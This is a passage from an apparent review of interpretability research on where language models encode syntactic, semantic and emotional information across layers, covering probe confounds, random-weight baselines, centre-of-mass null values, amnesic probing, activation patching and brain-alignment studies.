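However, this result depends on how one labels the tasks. Three of the five "semantic" tasks involve identifying the tense of the verb or whether the subject or object is plural, and Niu and colleagues agree that these are arguably grammatical. If we count them as syntax, τ for the same eight tasks rises to .60. This is weak evidence for the pipeline, since only two semantic tasks are left, but the change also makes .269 weak evidence against it.

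Niu and colleagues' objection to the expected layer is stronger. Tenney and colleagues' expected layers correlate at .93 with the pipeline order, but a measure of how concentrated the gains are correlates with that order almost as strongly, at −.87. All eight tasks have their largest gain in the first four layers, six of them in layer 1. The expected layer can therefore be high just because the remaining gains are spread out. If a 24-layer model makes 40% of its gain on a task in layer 1 and the rest evenly over layers 2 to 24, the expected layer is 8.2, although no layer after the first adds more than 3% of the total. Niu and colleagues argue that all three kinds of information could run in parallel through the network, with semantic information spread most evenly. But their own rank-based measure still tends to place later tasks in the pipeline deeper, correlating with the order at −.79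 (low values mean deeper tasks).

They also built a probe that learns separate layer weights for each sentence. On average, its preferred layers again distinguished surface tasks from the others but barely distinguished syntax from semantics (τ = .134). The preferred layer also varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of up to 2.4 layers depending on the task.

The choice of examples can change the order too. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, confirmed Tenney and colleagues' findings but also grouped the examples by how many tokens they span. Within every range of lengths, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities, but comparing long dependencies with short names reversed the order. By varying the mix of lengths, the team could get only 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven tasks. The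 order therefore isn't arbitrary, but a ranking from one dataset may not hold for another. Word lists pose the same problem, since in GPT-2 valence peaks later for words that the tokenizer splits.

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) comes closest to a reply. It cites both sides, describes syntax followed by semantics as the emerging consensus, and partially confirms that order with geometric methods. Li provides independent support without training probes on linguistic labels. He measured how unusual each token looks in RoBERTa's layers and found that grammatical errors generally stood out at earlier layers than semantic ones. It is therefore plausible that syntax comes before semantics on average, but this doesn't show which layer encodes any particular property.

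### Other ways to get a peak

The input embeddings already identify a word presented alone, so "built here" can only mean that a block put the information into a more usable form. This change would still matter, because attention and the MLP both begin by multiplying the vector by a matrix, and so can use linearly readable information more directly. A non-linear probe could help test this. If its scores stay flat while the linear probe's scores rise, the blocks are probably changing the format. But a non-linear probe can also learn more of the task itself. When Li and Subramani tried to identify a word's base form, non-linear probes had slightly higher accuracy than linear ones at most depths but lower selectivity.

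Information can also be copied from other words. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, asked models to name the emotion in short personal accounts and probed the last token of the prompt. In the 16-block Llama 3.2 1B, the last token first attended to emotionally important words in the account at layer 9, and probe accuracy levelled off at layer 10. The rise in accuracy therefore partly reflects when emotional information reaches the last token. Probes for word norms could be affected in a similar way when a word's vector is averaged over many sentences. "Funeral" often appears near other sad words, so attention could make its vector look more negative even if the network did nothing to the meaning of "funeral".

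Third, the probe may be reading something correlated with the property. If valence ratings correlate at .3 with word frequency, a probe that reads only frequency can reach an R² of .09, and its layer profile will follow frequency instead of valence. Measuring selectivity doesn't rule this out, because shuffling the ratings also breaks their link with frequency. A better check would be to predict the ratings from frequency first and probe only the residuals.

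A probe that seems to detect emotion in a passage may only be detecting emotional vocabulary. *Whether, Not Which* tests this with 96 vignettes that avoid emotion words, such as one about a table set for two with one plate untouched and a small urn across from it. Probes still distinguished these from neutral texts perfectly in all six models. Keywords also explained little of the larger models' ability to tell eight emotions apart. Without them, AUROC fell by 1.1% to 1.9% in models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and by 4.6% to 6.7% in the 1-billion-parameter models.

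A strong correlation with a confound doesn't prove that the confound is responsible, either. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) examined a method for finding the attention heads (separate units within attention) behind a model's social bias. In one model, the heads' bias scores correlated at −.95 with scores based only on answer length. But when Alam asked for one-sentence answers, length explained 1% of the variation in the selected heads' scores. Across all the prompts, prompt wording explained 64%.

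Finally, the architecture could produce the curve without any learning. In a copy of the network with random weights, each token has a random vector at layer 0, so a probe can't predict ratings for new words, except perhaps through shared subwords. After one block of random attention, the vector for "funeral" also contains traces of the words around it. Averaging that vector over 50 sentences gives a rough record of the words that appear near "funeral", which is the kind of information used to build static word vectors. A probe might then predict valence slightly better than chance, which would make the profile rise after layer 0.

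The control is to run the same probes on several untrained copies of the model and compare the full layer-by-layer curves. Shuffling the ratings can't replace this control, because it tests what a probe can learn from noise rather than what random blocks do to real text. Alam cites work by Méloux and colleagues in which interpretability methods produced plausible explanations even for randomly initialised networks.

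### A null value for the centre of mass

Even a flat profile has a centre of mass if one doesn't subtract the lowest score. With L layers it is

(1/L) Σ ℓ/L = (L + 1)/(2L)

or .52 for 24 layers and .51 for 64. A property with a centre of mass of .52 may therefore be equally readable everywhere, and it would be a mistake to say that the network builds it in the middle.

Tikhomirova and Wulff's version subtracts the lowest score, so it is undefined (0/0) for an exactly flat profile. Real scores always contain some noise, and if that noise is independent and equally large at every layer, the average result is again (L + 1)/(2L).

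Smooth errors are more troublesome. After the subtraction, a profile that rises in a straight line has a centre of mass of 2(L + 1)/(3L), and one that falls in a straight line has a centre of mass of (L + 1)/(3L). With 24 layers, these are .69 and .35. The slope cancels out, so a rise of .001 over the whole network gives the same .69 as a rise of .3. Two properties can therefore appear to be a third of the network apart even when both profiles are practically flat.

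Alam's study shows how to use a null value. The original method's proponents had reported that bias was concentrated in late layers. Counting layers from 0, Alam compared the centre of mass with its value for a uniform spread:

| Model | Layers | Centre of mass | Uniform spread | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 11.72 | 13.5 | .011 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13.67 | 15.5 | .021 |

Both results are early compared with chance, though without the fourth column one might describe them as "middle layers". The early concentration depended on a detail of the method that the original description did not specify, but none of the eight combinations of model and settings showed the late concentration.

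For word norms, the centre of mass from an untrained copy of the model would be a better null value than a uniform spread, because it includes any slope across layers that comes from the architecture. Bootstrapping the centre of mass would show how much it varies by chance.

### Removing a property

A more direct way to find out whether a network uses a property is to remove it and see what happens. Elazar and colleagues (2021) called this amnesic probing. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the logic in four steps:

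1. Check that a probe can find the property.
2. Remove the property and check whether the model predicts words less accurately.
3. Remove the same amount of random information and check that this does less damage.
4. Add the property back and check that performance recovers.

In the simplest case, the researcher removes the direction w that a linear probe uses:

h̃ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

The new vector h̃ has no component along w. One removal is often not enough, because a second probe can find the property along another direction. The original procedure therefore repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction, which can also remove other information. The 2025 paper proposes two more precise methods. One of them, LEACE, removes all linearly readable traces of a property while changing the vectors as little as possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that removal can still leave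 some of the property behind or damage other properties. For example, if the directions for valence and frequency have a cosine of .3, removing valence also removes 9% of the squared length of the frequency direction.

There seems to be little work of this kind on word meaning. The closest example is *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026), which tests relations such as the one between "dog" and "animal". The experiment added or removed the internal features that mattered most to a probe, at the layer where the effect was largest. Only Llama 3.1 showed strong effects from both adding and removing features. Adding them shifted predictions by at least .66 on the study's measure, and removing them lowered predictions of the target relation by at least .24. Random features had less than a tenth of the effect. But the experiment tested what drives the probe's predictions, so it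 is weaker evidence about how the model uses the relation to choose its next word.

The shape of a layer profile reveals little about how much a model depends on each layer, and a cruder experiment shows this in two models with similar profiles. Scott and colleagues found that the distance between two senses of a word rises and then falls with depth in three decoders. They then set a single layer's activations to zero and measured how much of the difference between the two contexts' predictions disappeared in later layers. In Qwen2.5-32B, zeroing any layer up to about layer 30 of 64 removed 100% of the difference, and the figure then fell to about 10%. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing a late layer still removed 95%. The test is crude because zeroing a layer destroys far more than the word's sense.

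Even a clean removal at layer 20 would show only that later blocks depend on the property, not that layer 20 built it. To test whether layer 20 built it, one could remove the property at layer 19 and check whether a new probe can detect it at layer 20. If so, block 20 has rebuilt it from information the removal missed, perhaps from other words in the sentence.

### Swapping activations between inputs

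Activation patching replaces a hidden state from one input with the hidden state from another at the same layer, then lets the network continue. Tak and colleagues used it to transfer emotions between texts. In Llama 3.2 1B, swapping the last token's hidden state had no effect in the early layers, but from about layer 10 onward it usually changed the model's answer to the other text's emotion. As with Scott and colleagues' swaps, those in the last layers are bound to work.

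Swapping separate components is more informative. Replacing only the attention output worked at layers 9 to 11 but not later, and replacing only the MLP output worked at slightly later layers. All ten models showed a similar mid-depth peak. Each swap covered five neighbouring layers, so the location is approximate. Together with the attention patterns, the results suggest that these layers collect emotional information at the last token and then process it. This is much better evidence for a location than the probe curve alone, but the prompt asked for an emotion, and the same layers may do something else in ordinary text.

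A successful swap may also transfer less information than it seems to. In *Whether, Not Which*, inserting activations from texts with emotion words helped models classify vignettes without such words, even when the text and the vignette expressed different emotions. The swap must have transferred something more general than a particular emotion, such as the fact that the text is emotional.

The layer that best separates a word's senses also need not have the most influence on the output. In Qwen2.5-32B, the senses were furthest apart in the middle layers, where Scott and colleagues' swaps made 66% to 69% of the ten most likely next words match the other context. Swaps in the late layers raised this to 95%. Early swaps gave 23% to 24%, but some of those words may have been likely in both contexts already.

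### Following the profile through training

If the architecture alone produced a layer profile, the profile should exist before training and change little during it. In the saved versions of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B that Li and Subramani tested, selectivity for base forms kept rising during training, especially in the middle and late layers, but probes for inflection were already accurate on the earliest versions and improved only slightly. Within each model, both profiles come from the same architecture, so the difference must depend on the properties and what the network learns about them. But the earliest saved version has already had some training, so this comparison doesn't replace a test on an untrained copy.

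The clearest case of a peak that moves comes from brain research. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, used hidden states to predict brain activity in people listening to stories. They tested nine versions of Pythia-6.9B, from 1,000 to 143,000 training steps. A peak emerged during training and settled at layer 13 of 32. They also found that the best layer tends to move earlier as models grow and train for longer, which architecture alone can't explain.

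### Two phases of depth and the brain

Cheng and Antonello argue that decoders first build a rich representation of the text and then turn it into a prediction. They used brain scans of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts. In OPT-1.3b, a 24-block decoder, layer 17 predicted brain activity best, and the next word started to become much easier to read from the hidden states at that same layer. The layers that predicted brain activity well also had a high intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways the hidden states vary. Across layers, the two measures correlated at .85 to .96 in four models.

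Smooth curves correlate easily, though, and one of the two alternative measures of dimension had a correlation of −.05 in Pythia. The switch to prediction was also more gradual in Pythia than in OPT. Even so, the match between the two peaks fits the finding that decoders' last layers predict word norms poorly.

In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) suggest instead that brain scores mostly reflect information about words that persists through all the layers. They used brain recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. The brain regions that the models predicted well stayed much the same from layer to layer. Contextual vectors didn't consistently beat static ones, and neither intrinsic dimension nor the difficulty of predicting the next word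 followed the layer profile.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Yang and colleagues worked mainly with versions of BERT, which don't predict the next word, so a second phase is less likely to appear in them. They also had only about an hour and a half of listening per person and averaged the signal over 416 brain regions, either of which could blur differences between layers. But Cheng and Antonello's evidence comes from just three people and two model families. If static word vectors predict brain activity nearly as well as the best layer, a peak in brain prediction is weak evidence of where a network builds word meaning. Testing both kinds of model on the 20-hour recordings, with static vectors and untrained copies as baselines, would show how much of the peak comes from processing context.
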